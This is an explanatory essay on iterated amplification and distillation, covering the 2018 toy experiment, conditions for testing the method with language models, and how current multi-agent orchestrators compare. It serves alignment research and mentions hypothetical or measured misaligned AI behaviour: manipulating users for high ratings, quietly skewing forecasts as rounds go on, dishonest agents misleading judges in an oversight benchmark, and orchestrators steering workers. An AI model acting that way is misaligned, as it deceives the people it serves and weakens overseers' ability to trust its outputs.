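# Training on orchestrated outputs as a test of iterated amplification

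## How iterated amplification is meant to work

Iterated amplification, often called IDA (iterated distillation and amplification), is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge. A human, or a model that imitates one, directs several copies of a model as they work on a problem together. Developers then train the model to give the group's answer by itself, and use copies of the improved model in the next round. Paul Christiano developed the idea in a series of essays and tried a small version of it with colleagues at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is the main technical statement of the proposal.

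### Tasks without a training signal

A learning system needs a training signal that measures how well it is doing, such as a label for each example or a reward after each action. For some tasks, a short program can supply the signal, for example by scoring a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For many others, people supply it by labelling images or rating what a model did. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, points to tasks where neither source works, such as designing a complicated transit system or managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

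Christiano and colleagues describe such tasks as "beyond human scale". One person cannot do them, or take in enough of what the system observes to judge whether it did them well. The results can sometimes show this later, since several years of economic growth are evidence about an economic policy, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive.

In practice, developers rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. Problems arise when a system optimises the proxy hard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a developer who cares about long-term benefit to society but can measure only users' reported satisfaction. A system that maximises reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A better training signal would therefore help with safety as well as extend the range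 of tasks a model can learn.

### One question, several copies

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. A model asked directly would give a snap judgement. Training the model to imitate human planners would help only up to a point, because their judgements may be far from the best available. Training it on how real transit systems turned out would mean waiting about ten years for each data point.

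Christiano and colleagues propose dividing the question among copies of the model. A human asks one copy which design is more useful, another which costs more in total, and a third what could go wrong with each. Each of these questions can be divided further. The cost of a design includes construction, which can be roughly estimated from comparable projects, as well as long-term maintenance and disruption during building. Its usefulness depends on which routes and groups of riders it serves badly, and on how much traffic the bottlenecks can carry. The human then weighs the answers and decides.

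Amplification means getting better answers from a model by having several copies of it work on a problem together, or by giving one copy more time. The copies can also run one after another, so that an answer about costs shapes the next question about risks. Working together does not have to be efficient. Even if ten copies together do only ten per cent better than one copy alone, the single copy can still learn from their answer.

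Commercial systems now use much the same division of labour, with a model in the human's place. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that analyses a user's query, creates other agents to investigate different aspects of it, and compiles their results into a final answer. An orchestrator is a model instance that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. A worker, or subagent, is an instance that receives one of the parts. The two can go back and forth a good deal. In the system described in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a worker that needs different settings pauses and returns control to the orchestrator, which adjusts them and lets the same worker resume.

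Distillation, the other half of the proposal, trains a model to give the amplified system's answers directly, with less computation. In the transit case, the training example contains the original question and the group's final verdict, but not the questions about costs and riders. After training on enough such pairs, the model should go from question to verdict in one step, and it may use a quite different method from the group's. Christiano and colleagues regard this freedom as important because splitting an interesting problem into pieces and solving each alone is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

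The training questions must also include small ones, because the next group of workers will be copies of the trained model. A model that has only practised comparing whole designs will do poorly when asked to estimate the maintenance costs of a tram line.

### The cycle

One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round. After it, the trained model serves as the worker in the next amplification. In symbols:

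X(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(X(t)))

Here X(t) is the model after t rounds. Amplify(X(t)) is the slow system made up of copies of X(t) and whoever directs them. Distill is the procedure that trains a single fast model, X(t+1), on that system's answers. The formula omits the director, but *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, writes the amplified system as Amplify(H, A[n]), where H is a human and A[n] is the agent after n rounds.

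In the original design, X(0) answers at random, so the first group performs no better than the human alone. The human can still answer the easiest questions without help, and the model learns to copy those answers. The human can then take a slightly harder question, break it into easy ones and rely on the model's replies. The model learns these harder answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. The method requires people to be able to do the smallest pieces of a task and to recognise how larger tasks divide into smaller ones. In OpenAI's example, nobody can vouch for the security of a whole network, but a person can tell whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious, and can see that defending the network means considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact.

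If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the human would have answered. The ideal version of that team is called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Human consulting HCH". Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, explains it with the example of Rosa, who faces a problem too large for her working memory and her lifetime. She gives parts of it to copies of herself, each of whom can divide their part among further copies, without limit. No computer could run HCH, but it serves as a target and as a way to ask what the method could achieve if every distillation were perfect.

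The process is described in separate rounds partly to make it easier to explain. Christiano and colleagues ran amplification and training at the same time, so the model's training target kept changing as the model improved. In a comment on Nguyen's explainer, Christiano says that the iteration should take exactly as long as the training. Distinct rounds are still easier to reason about and measure.

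### Where the goal comes from

The formula contains no measure of success. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, went through a similar cycle, but the rules of the game determined who won. In iterated amplification, the goal is implicit in how the director splits the question and combines the answers. A planner who asks which groups of riders each design serves badly will reach a different verdict from one who asks only about the construction bill. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, and facts about trams aren't enough to make that decision. The model is supposed to learn these value judgements along with the skill.

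Training requires too many questions for a person to direct the group on each one. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H', to predict which subquestion the human would ask next and what the human would conclude at the end. H' should need far fewer examples than X, since dividing a task is easier than solving it. It also needs constant updating, because the answers the human reacts to change as X improves.

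They add in passing that a sufficiently good X might take over work such as finding a useful subquestion. In today's orchestrators, a model instance already does this work when it directs other instances. No person decides case by case what to ask or how to weigh the replies, and the goal comes from the model's earlier training and the instructions its developers and users wrote. That may be good enough, but it moves the source of the goal from the human to the model that the cycle is going to retrain. A change in the model's judgement would alter the standard for judging answers as well as the answers themselves.

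### A teacher built from copies of the student

In most of machine learning, distillation means that a large model teaches a small one. *SAGE-32B* (2026) is a typical case. Its developers had DeepSeek, the teacher, work through tasks on websites and computer desktops. From this they built a data set of five million trajectories (full records of an agent working on a task) to train a model with 32 billion parameters. They call the procedure "Distillation and Amplification", but they started from the premise that larger models succeed at difficult uses of tools where smaller ones fail, and the training transferred this existing skill to a smaller model.

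In iterated amplification, the teacher consists of copies of the student, plus the extra computation they use and the decisions of whoever coordinates them. There is no bigger model to learn from, so any improvement has to come from the extra computation and the coordination. The method is attractive because no existing model limits how capable the student can become, but it also has no better-informed teacher to correct a mistake that all the copies make.

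### Why distil at all

The group already gives better answers than the single model, but the number of calls it needs is the first obstacle to using it directly. Suppose each question divides into ten subquestions. One level of division takes ten calls to the worker, two levels take a hundred, and six levels take a million at the bottom of the tree alone. Distilling after every level reduces this number. In each round, the group needs only about ten calls to answer a training question, because each worker already answers in one step what used to take a whole branch of the tree. After six rounds, a single call to X(6) approximates the result of those million calls. Training takes a large number of questions per round, but the developers do this computation once, not every time somebody asks a question.

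Real systems make far fewer than a million calls, but the extra computation is still noticeable. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent systems typically used about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many.

The other obstacle is that the model doesn't change when a group solves a hard problem. The next group starts with the same abilities, so it can't solve harder problems than the last one did unless it is larger. Only training the model on the group's answers changes the abilities the next group starts with.

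In Nguyen's simple formula, amplification raises a model's ability from X to X + a, and distillation, which always loses something, lowers it to X + a − d. A round improves the model only when a is greater than d. Distillation also makes sense only when the amplified system costs more to run than the model that imitates it, since otherwise the result is just a worse copy. The formula is less precise than it looks, because ability is not one number, and a round could easily improve a model's cost estimates while worsening its judgment of what riders need. It is still useful for separating what the group adds from what training loses.

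### Two promises

The hope is that capability rises with each round of iterated amplification and that alignment carries over from each model to the next. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability.

Rising capability depends on whether tasks can be divided usefully. Christiano and colleagues support the idea by pointing to human organisations, which often do far better than any of their members despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of one model should not have. Recent experience with orchestrators is more mixed. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that delegation tends to help on long tasks whose parts have few links between them, while a single agent often does better where the steps depend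 closely on one another. Adding more agents, or letting agents delegate to further agents, did not reliably help. On tightly coupled tasks, *a* is small or negative, so distillation has little or no gain to pass on. Some work may not be divisible at all. Writing a good textbook on general relativity seems to require somebody who understands the subject, and it is hard to see how many workers, each with a small piece of the job and a day to do it, could write one without that understanding.

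The hope for alignment rests on a different argument, roughly that if every worker does its small piece as the overseer would wish, the group should also act as the overseer would wish, and a model that merely imitates the group should acquire no new aims. Each step is open to dispute. In a 2018 critique on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that he could see no concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked at once, and he called the difficulties severe, not minor or technical.

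Neither promise follows from the other, so evidence that a cycle makes models more capable is not, by itself, evidence that it keeps them aligned. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but mistaken, and teaching him everything about his employer would make him more useful but no more aligned. The reverse case, in which a model becomes more capable but less aligned, is more worrying. A model could get better at forecasting passenger numbers in every round while acquiring a tendency to skew its forecasts in favour of one design, and a test of its forecasting skill on other questions might never reveal this. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) therefore judges iterated amplification and its rivals separately on alignment and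 on competitiveness.

Christiano and colleagues tested the full cycle only on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in the human's role, and left a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work. Companies now routinely carry out the first half of the cycle, amplification. They have model instances split up questions and pool the answers, and they can measure how much better the pooled answers are. These measurements are evidence about amplification, but they don't show what happens when developers train a model on the pooled answers, use that model as the worker in the next group, and repeat the process.

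## The 2018 experiment and the conditions for a full test

Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems from computer science in 2018. Every question had a known correct answer, so the team could check what the model had learned without training it on those answers.

### Four processes at once

Training ran four processes in parallel. In the first, H (the director) asked X (the model in training) a fixed number of subquestions and then gave a final answer. The system stored the whole exchange. The second process trained the predictor H' on these records.

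The third process uses H' in place of H to answer many new questions, and keeps only each question and its final answer. The fourth trains X to predict those answers from the questions.

Each question concerns a context, such as a network of 64 points joined by 128 arrows. X reads the whole context, while H and H' can learn about it only by asking subquestions. The system directly returns the true answer to the simplest subquestions, such as whether an arrow leads from one point to another, and X answers the rest. If the replies contradict each other or don't provide enough information to answer the question, H returns a question mark.

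The worker in these exchanges used a running average of X's weights over about a thousand batches of training. Averaging seemed to make training more stable in early trials, and it did not noticeably slow learning. A full run took between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, so the worker was only slightly behind the current X.

The problems also grew during training, from size 8 to size 64. The difficulty rose whenever X correctly predicted at least 85 per cent of the amplified system's answers in its training data, leaving aside the question marks. Because X's predictions were not compared with the true answers, a group that made the same mistakes consistently could in principle have met this threshold too.

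| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after k applications of a permutation? | Apply half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable? | Look up its definition, evaluate the two variables it depends on, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for the label from there | 20,000 |
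| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

### Permutation powering by hand

A permutation σ sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. Applying it k times to x gives σ^k(x). H divides the question by two rules:

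σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

For example, a permutation of eight elements might send 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 7, 7 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The question is σ^12(1). Since 12 is twice 6, H asks X for σ^6(1), and X outputs 7. H then asks X for σ^6(7), X outputs 5, and H returns 5. Twelve single steps from 1 also lead to 5. The training example for X pairs the question σ^12(1) with the answer 5.

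X can supply the sixth power because it has already learned from groups in which H asked for third powers, such as σ^3(1) = 2 and σ^3(2) = 7. H can work out a third power without X by looking up three single steps. The hardest questions, with powers from 32 to 63, are four doublings above that. No group covers all the levels, because H divides each question only once and X has to answer the subquestions from what it has already learned. Each context also has a new permutation, so X has to learn a method that works for any permutation instead of memorising answers.

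In this arrangement, H does not notice when X makes a mistake. If X wrongly gives σ^6(1) as 8, H next asks for σ^6(8), X correctly answers 2, and H returns 2. This final answer is wrong, and X then trains on it.

Finding a shortest path is closer to a search. To choose the first point on the way, H takes a suggestion from X and compares it with a second suggestion or a randomly chosen neighbour. If both are valid next steps, H asks X about the distances and keeps the one closer to the destination. If X is slightly better than chance at judging distances, this comparison can produce better routes than X would suggest unaided, and X can then learn from them. This task needed the most calls to H, followed by union find, whose full procedure uses similar ideas.

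### Results

Christiano and colleagues compared X with a model that learned from the true answers. X learned all five tasks, needing at most modestly more training steps. It also needed about twice as much computation per question. The system called X and H' between three and ten times to produce each answer, and X trained on each answer about ten times before the system discarded it, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them.

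Iterated amplification needed much less expert help than supervised learning. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, at least hundreds of times more. If a person had to supply each example, only the smaller number would be practical. However, the decompositions in this experiment were simple, and the team expected realistic tasks to require far more calls.

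An appendix reports accuracy on permutation powering separately for each depth, the number of divisions a question needs. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level below, because it needed several correct replies from X to get one answer right. Whether these two losses build up over many rounds depends on how far further training repairs them.

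Möhn's *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* describes a small rerun with the 2018 method to study the effect of a director that sometimes fails. The student became more reliable than the amplified system that taught it. A plausible explanation is that random failures don't form a pattern a model can learn, so training partly averages them out. Möhn warned that experiments this small yield few insights.

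### Six conditions

The 2018 experiment showed that the cycle can be stable without an external measure of success. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it gave no evidence on whether people can divide interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy divisions. A hand-written algorithm took the human's place and always divided the question sensibly, and the simplest subquestions always received correct answers. The team also chose in advance a set of training questions that covered every subquestion the algorithm might ask. For real tasks, the designer would have to choose this set.

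They did not measure alignment at all, and these tasks left little to measure. A permutation question has one right answer and involves no value judgement. X also began with no habits, whereas a language model starts with knowledge, preferences and possibly a readiness to cut corners. A test with language models would have to keep the structure of the 2018 experiment and fill these gaps. That leads to six conditions:

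1. The student is the same model that served as worker.
2. The amplified system gives better answers than a single copy.
3. The amplified system's answers are the training target, and no external check decides which of them count.
4. The trained student answers at lower cost, without the orchestration.
5. The student returns as worker for several rounds.
6. The experimenters measure errors and alignment in every round.

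The 2018 experiment met the first five conditions, although it trained continuously instead of in separate rounds. It met only half of the sixth, because the team measured errors but not alignment.

The 2018 experiment automatically met the requirement that the group beat a single copy, because X knew nothing at first and H's rules guaranteed that correct replies would combine into a correct answer. Neither condition holds for an orchestrated language model, so the experimenters have to measure the group's advantage in each round. A division of labour that helps the original model may not help its third successor, which can already do the whole task in one go.

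Condition 3, which rules out an external check, separates iterated amplification from related methods. Hubinger defines imitative amplification as training a model M simply to imitate Amp(M), the amplified system, and notes that in practice the human need not take part every time. If an external check decides which answers are good, the training goal no longer comes from how the group divides and combines its work, so the experiment can't show whether that process provides a good enough goal.

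Using less compute without orchestration can be a harder condition to meet than it sounds, because training can also make a model better at delegating. *Re-Tuning* (2024) trained language models to call themselves on smaller parts of a problem. To compute a longer sum, for example, the model opens a new context to add 34 and 78, which opens another to add 4 and 8, and each context passes its result back up. Training improves this recursion, but the model still needs all the calls when somebody uses it, so no round has compressed the group's work into a single step.

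The last condition is to measure in every round, because a single score at the end may not show earlier changes. Errors might fall for two rounds and then rise, or a trait might appear in the first round and stay constant afterwards. In Hubinger's version of the proposal, Amp(M) also oversees M whenever the training target changes. This safeguard is useful but can't replace outside measurement, because an overseer that relies on copies of M may share M's mistakes.

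### Hard cases

Suppose ten copies of the model answer a question, and the developers keep the question for training only if eight copies agree. This vote decides what the student learns, but it rests entirely on the model's own judgement, so it does not count as an external check. A run with such a filter can meet condition 3.

A vote among copies of a model can't correct a mistake that all the copies make. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained models further on their own answers to slightly harder arithmetic problems, using the majority answer across several independently trained models. Models trained on identical data still differed widely on longer multiplications, and the vote made use of those differences. Ten copies of one language model differ much less, since they share the same weights and vary only through chance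 and instructions. A vote among them removes occasional errors but leaves consistent ones in place. It also tilts the training data towards questions that are already easy for the model, so the experimenters should report accuracy on the discarded questions as well.

A unit test, a short program that checks whether code behaves correctly, breaks condition 3 when it is used as the filter. This holds even if the group wrote all the code, because the test selects which code the student learns from. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) also breaks the condition, since it studied a model that trained on its own verified outputs, with an exact interpreter for a small string-transformation language available to check them. Such loops can work well, but they are forms of expert iteration, in which a policy learns from a search guided by an outside measure of success.

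Outside information doesn't count as a check if it helps the group reach an answer but doesn't grade that answer. In 2018, for example, H received true answers to its simplest questions, and a worker today may run a calculation or look something up. A worker may also write and run its own tests while working on a program, because the model chooses what to test and how to interpret the results. Tests from the developers do count as a check if they determine whether the finished program enters the training data.

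A run with only one round fails condition 5, however large the gain. It does show that a model can learn from its own group, but it never uses the trained model as a worker. Training may have made the model worse at the small subquestions that the next group would need answered, and only a second round would show this.

A loop with a stronger outside teacher anywhere in it fails condition 1. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* points out that the teacher's level then caps any apparent novelty, and that nobody can tell whether the loop itself produced the gain. The case is less clear when the workers are copies of the student but a more capable model directs them. The 2018 design also had an outside director, but it could only divide questions and combine replies. A strong language model in that position could solve the problem itself and include its solution in the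 final answer. Experimenters could check for this by replacing the workers' replies with useless ones. If the director's answers stay just as good, the student is learning from the director and not from the group.

### The control arms

A rise in the student's score is not enough to show that the group's answers caused it, because any extra training may help by making the model more familiar with the type of question or the expected format. The test needs a control arm in which the same model trains on answers from a single copy working alone, with the same questions and number of rounds. The difference in scores between the two arms measures amplification's contribution.

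Christiano and colleagues did not need this arm because their model initially answered at random, and random answers would have taught it nothing. A pretrained language model already answers many questions correctly, and training on those answers could change it in ways that look like progress.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides an example of such a control arm. The researchers trained a model on examples generated by its predecessor, repeated this over several cycles, and scored a chosen trait in each cycle. Every cycle began with a fresh copy of the same starting model, so traits could pass from one cycle to the next only through the data. When they trained base models on free-form documents, the trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. If a trait grew in most runs with orchestrated answers but stayed flat in runs like these, the orchestration would be the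 likely cause.

The arms also need equal amounts of data. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), the researchers first accumulated solutions from round to round. Performance improved, but the larger dataset might have been the reason. They then kept one unique solution per question and replaced the whole dataset every round. Their models still made meaningful gains, which more data could not explain.

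Another control arm, which the 2018 comparison included, trains the model on true answers. It shows how much the model loses by learning from its own group's answers instead. If both arms level off at the same score, the limit probably lies in the model or the training method. If the arm trained on true answers keeps improving after the other levels off, the group's answers are more likely the problem.

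A full test should also compare the trained model with the original, allowing many attempts at each problem. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, self-training raised performance over the rounds, but with enough attempts the untrained model overtook the trained one in every training run. Training had made the model better at producing solutions it could already find. This is useful because it saves attempts, but it falls short of the hope that each round will produce a model that can solve problems no earlier model could.

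### Measuring errors with a held-back answer key

Condition 6 requires measuring errors, and condition 3 rules out an external check during training. A test can meet both as long as it doesn't use the answer key in training. In the 2018 experiment, X learned from the group's answers, and the experimenters scored it against the true answers on a separate set of questions.

The answer key can influence the final model even if the model never trains on it. This happens if the experimenters stop at the round with the best score, drop a round that went badly, or choose the orchestrator's instructions by comparing scores. They should make these choices beforehand or on different tasks. The 2018 experiment had a mild version of this problem because the team chose some training settings based on earlier experiments with true answers.

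*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that handles the key in much the same way. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task in question. The design, called sandwiching, comes from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, by training it or by other means, without help from experts or from anything experts have written. Experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

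The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model beyond human ability, except that here experts can find their mistakes. Researchers may revise the method between cycles, but they aim for one that works on the first attempt, without feedback from the experts. A full test of iterated amplification could follow the same plan, with the orchestrator and its workers in place of the non-experts. The experimenters would open the answer key only after each round, and only to record the score.

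Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their experiment. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts, and their participants could talk to the model but not train it. One group of five answered exam questions from many subjects. Another group had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, too little time to read it through. With the model's help, participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

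Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group who had done far better than the rest without help (84 per cent against 57 on the exam questions), because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply. The result is good evidence that a person and an unreliable model can do better together than either does alone. It covers only amplification, because they thought the answers from such teams could probably be used to update the model but did not try it.

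A test with an answer key can only use questions that somebody can already answer, but iterated amplification is meant for questions that nobody can. Sandwiching brings the test closer to this intended use by choosing tasks that are too hard for the people or models in the loop, but somebody else must still know the answers.

### Measuring alignment

Accuracy is a poor measure of alignment, even when every correct answer is known. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever an AI agent claims. Current models mostly argue for the correct answer when given the choice, so this judge would be right most of the time despite providing no oversight.

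They propose to measure how much an arrangement favours an honest agent over a dishonest one. The agent argues once for the true answer and once for the false one, and each time the judge states how probable the agent's answer seems. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the agent argue for it, and p(false) is the corresponding probability for the false answer. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A difference of zero means that lying works as well as telling the truth.

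Their list of oversight proposals includes iterated amplification, but they did not test it. The measure would be easy to adapt, though. Experimenters could instruct one worker to argue for a false answer and see how often the orchestrator adopts it. If that happened more often with each round, the group would be getting easier to mislead, even if its ordinary accuracy was rising.

One of their findings is relevant to orchestrators that exchange messages with their workers. A judge who could question a single AI adviser did worse on this measure than a judge with no adviser, apparently because conversation gave the adviser more chances to manipulate. The judge did best when two opposing agents debated. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the only judge. The dishonest agents were ordinary models acting on instructions, and a model with its own aims might lie more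 skilfully.

The agent score difference measures how well a group withstands a dishonest worker. To test whether the student itself has become dishonest, the experimenters need to ask every new student the same set of questions, chosen to reveal its traits. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* offers a simple pattern, in which a separate model scored the outputs of each cycle from 1 to 100. The scoring model has to stay the same throughout, because if the latest student graded itself, a drift in its values could change the grades along with the behaviour.

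### Attempts since 2018

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) proposed three follow-up projects in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, but reported no results. One project would have applied the method to high-school mathematics and compared it with ordinary supervised learning. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues still found relatively little empirical work on scalable oversight, and named studies by Wu and colleagues and by Saunders and colleagues as exceptions. Searches up to October 2026 found no repeat of the 2018 design with language models.

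Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) makes the nearest claim to a full test. It announced five language models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that the company said it had trained by iterated distillation and amplification. The company started from existing Llama and Qwen models, used extra computation to get better answers, trained the models on the results and repeated the process. The amplification resembled step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses, so it was closer to one model thinking longer than to an orchestrator with workers. Deep Cogito said it used the method in all domains, including those where nobody can verify answers automatically.

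Some of the models in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) were trained mainly to improve the answers they give without visible reasoning, as condition 4 requires. The company trained its largest model on the reasoning process as well as the final output, and said in a footnote that distillation without the chains of thought is not useful. If that holds generally, it is a problem for the 2018 recipe, in which the student sees only questions and final answers.

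By this description, Deep Cogito may have met several of the conditions. But it did not report how many rounds it ran, how errors changed between rounds or whether any trait changed, and it published no control arm. It compared its models on standard benchmarks with models from other developers, whose training differed in many other ways. The scores may well be good, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from repeating the cycle.

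## What orchestrators do and which step they leave out

Deep Cogito said it trained its models on answers they had reached with extra computation. Most published orchestrators stop before this training step, once the group of models they direct has delivered its answer. When developers do train a model afterwards, they usually train it to direct the group better.

### From question to answer

*DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that divides questions much as the 2018 proposal intended. Suppose a user asks for the nickname of the city where a certain venue stands. The orchestrator, an instance of Qwen3.5-27B, writes a short program that sets out which workers to create, what each should do and whose results each one needs. One worker searches the web for the venue and reports its city. The program passes the city to a second worker, which looks up the nickname, and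 a third can check that both findings concern the same place. The orchestrator then receives the results and a record of every call, and writes either the final answer or, if something is missing, another program.

In the notation of the 2018 design, the workers are copies of X, the whole arrangement is Amplify(X), and the orchestrator does the work of H, the director. Unlike the hand-written H of 2018, a language model can divide a question badly or steer the group. Li and colleagues screened their training examples for three such faults. The orchestrator may present an unsupported claim to its workers as an established fact, tell a checker which answer to expect, or lose information between one worker and the next. The first two can also carry the orchestrator's own leanings into the final answer, and from there into the training data.

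Other systems don't divide the question. In ODSA (Meng and Zhang, 2026), the orchestrator may not attempt the problem itself and has three possible actions. Given a hard exam question, it starts with "discover", which sends the whole question to a fresh copy of the model with an approach to try. If two copies return conflicting answers, "compare" gives a new copy the reasoning steps behind both and asks it to resolve the conflict, if necessary with its own answer. "Accept" proposes an answer as final. A verifier that sees only the question and the proposed answer then tries to refute it. If it succeeds, its own answer is added to the candidates and the orchestrator continues. The orchestrator can make up to 20 worker calls, a limit that resets after every successful refutation, and can propose an answer at most five times.

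ODSA uses one model for every role, which makes it a clean case of amplification. But each solver still works on the whole problem, so ODSA does not test whether dividing a task lets a model solve it when it otherwise couldn't.

Adding a distillation step would be simple. ODSA always returns an answer that a single worker wrote, so a developer could store each question with its accepted answer and train the model on several thousand such pairs. But on a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, ODSA with Google's Gemma 4 was right 60.7 per cent of the time. Without an answer key to filter them, about four in ten training examples from similar questions would have wrong answers. Meng and Zhang used the answers only to score the system and left the model unchanged.

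### What changes after a run

*Skill-MAS* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) does carry lessons from one run to the next, in a written guide that tells the orchestrator how to divide tasks, set up workers and connect them. In each round, the orchestrator attempts every task several times. A language model then compares the better and worse runs on the hardest and least predictable tasks and rewrites the guide. After the last round, the researchers keep the version that scored best on a validation set. The paper describes this as distilling experience into principles, but all the learning is in the guide. The orchestrator's weights stay the same, so the cycle improves Amplify and leaves X unchanged. The guide also works with other models, as one would expect of plain text.

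The same three researchers changed the orchestrator's weights in another project. In Lin, Yang and Qin (2026), *MAS-Loop*, the orchestrator designs a team of workers for a task, the team attempts it, and a second model called the refiner reads the record and repairs the design. It might add a worker, rewrite a role or cut a connection. The repaired team then attempts the same task. The orchestrator's reward is

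r = s − 0.3 × max(s′ − s, 0)

where s is the first team's score and s′ the repaired team's. If the first team fails with a score of 0 and the repaired one succeeds with a score of 1, the orchestrator receives −0.3, because its design had a fault that somebody could fix. Both scores depend on the known correct answers. The orchestrator and refiner start from an 8-billion-parameter model, while the workers are instances of a larger one whose weights never change.

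Moonshot's Agent Swarm, part of its Kimi models, is the best-documented commercial example. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the field up to 4 May 2026 and found no other industrial system whose developers disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot reported up to 100 subagents for Kimi K2.5 and up to 300 for K2.6. The reward combines task performance with separate terms for working in parallel and for finishing. No term rewards the model for answering without subagents, and the term for parallel work encourages it to use them.

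Some developers train the workers. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes subagents that learn to search, organise memory or plan for a main model whose weights stay fixed. In one design, a search worker earns a reward when the main model answers correctly from the documents it found. The worker learns to supply better documents but not to give the final answer. Li and colleagues also mention MetaAgent-X, which uses reinforcement learning to train a team's designers and workers together.

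| System | Described by | What changes | What guides the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSA | Meng and Zhang | Nothing | – |
| Skill-MAS | Lin and colleagues | A written guide for the orchestrator | Benchmark scores |
| MAS-Loop | Lin and colleagues | Weights of the orchestrator and refiner | Known correct answers |
| DynaFlow | Li and colleagues | Weights of the orchestrator | Successful runs directed by another model |
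| Kimi Agent Swarm | Zhang | Weights of the orchestrator | Rewards for performance, parallel work and finishing |
| Search subagents | *Adaptation of Agentic AI* | Weights of the worker | Whether the main model answers correctly |
| OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code | Zhang | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

None of the systems in the table with disclosed methods trains its worker to give the group's answer without the group's help. The table is only a selection, though, so it can't show how common the practice is. In Zhang's pool of 84 works, also a selection, training signals attach to individual agents more often than to the orchestrator. Researchers therefore train the members of a team quite often, but they train them to play their part in the team.

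### Learning to delegate

The difference from distillation is easiest to see in the training examples. DynaFlow's developers had a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Max, direct the same workers. From runs that ended in a correct answer, they took the question q, the director's opening reasoning r and the program a that it wrote for the workers. They trained the orchestrator to minimise

L = −Σ log π(r, a | q)

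where π is the probability that the orchestrator assigns to that reasoning and program when it reads q (and some standing instructions). Distillation in the sense of the 2018 experiment would instead minimise

L = −Σ log π(y | q)

where y is the group's final answer. Training on programs teaches the model what to ask its workers, and somebody still has to run them, whereas a model trained on final answers could do without them.

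Training the orchestrator corresponds to training H' in the 2018 design. MAS-Loop and DynaFlow have no counterpart to training X, and in both the training signal comes from outside the group, from known answers or a stronger model. The workers' abilities stay the same. A better plan can make fuller use of them, but if no worker can do a subtask, it won't get done unless the orchestrator finds a way to divide it further.

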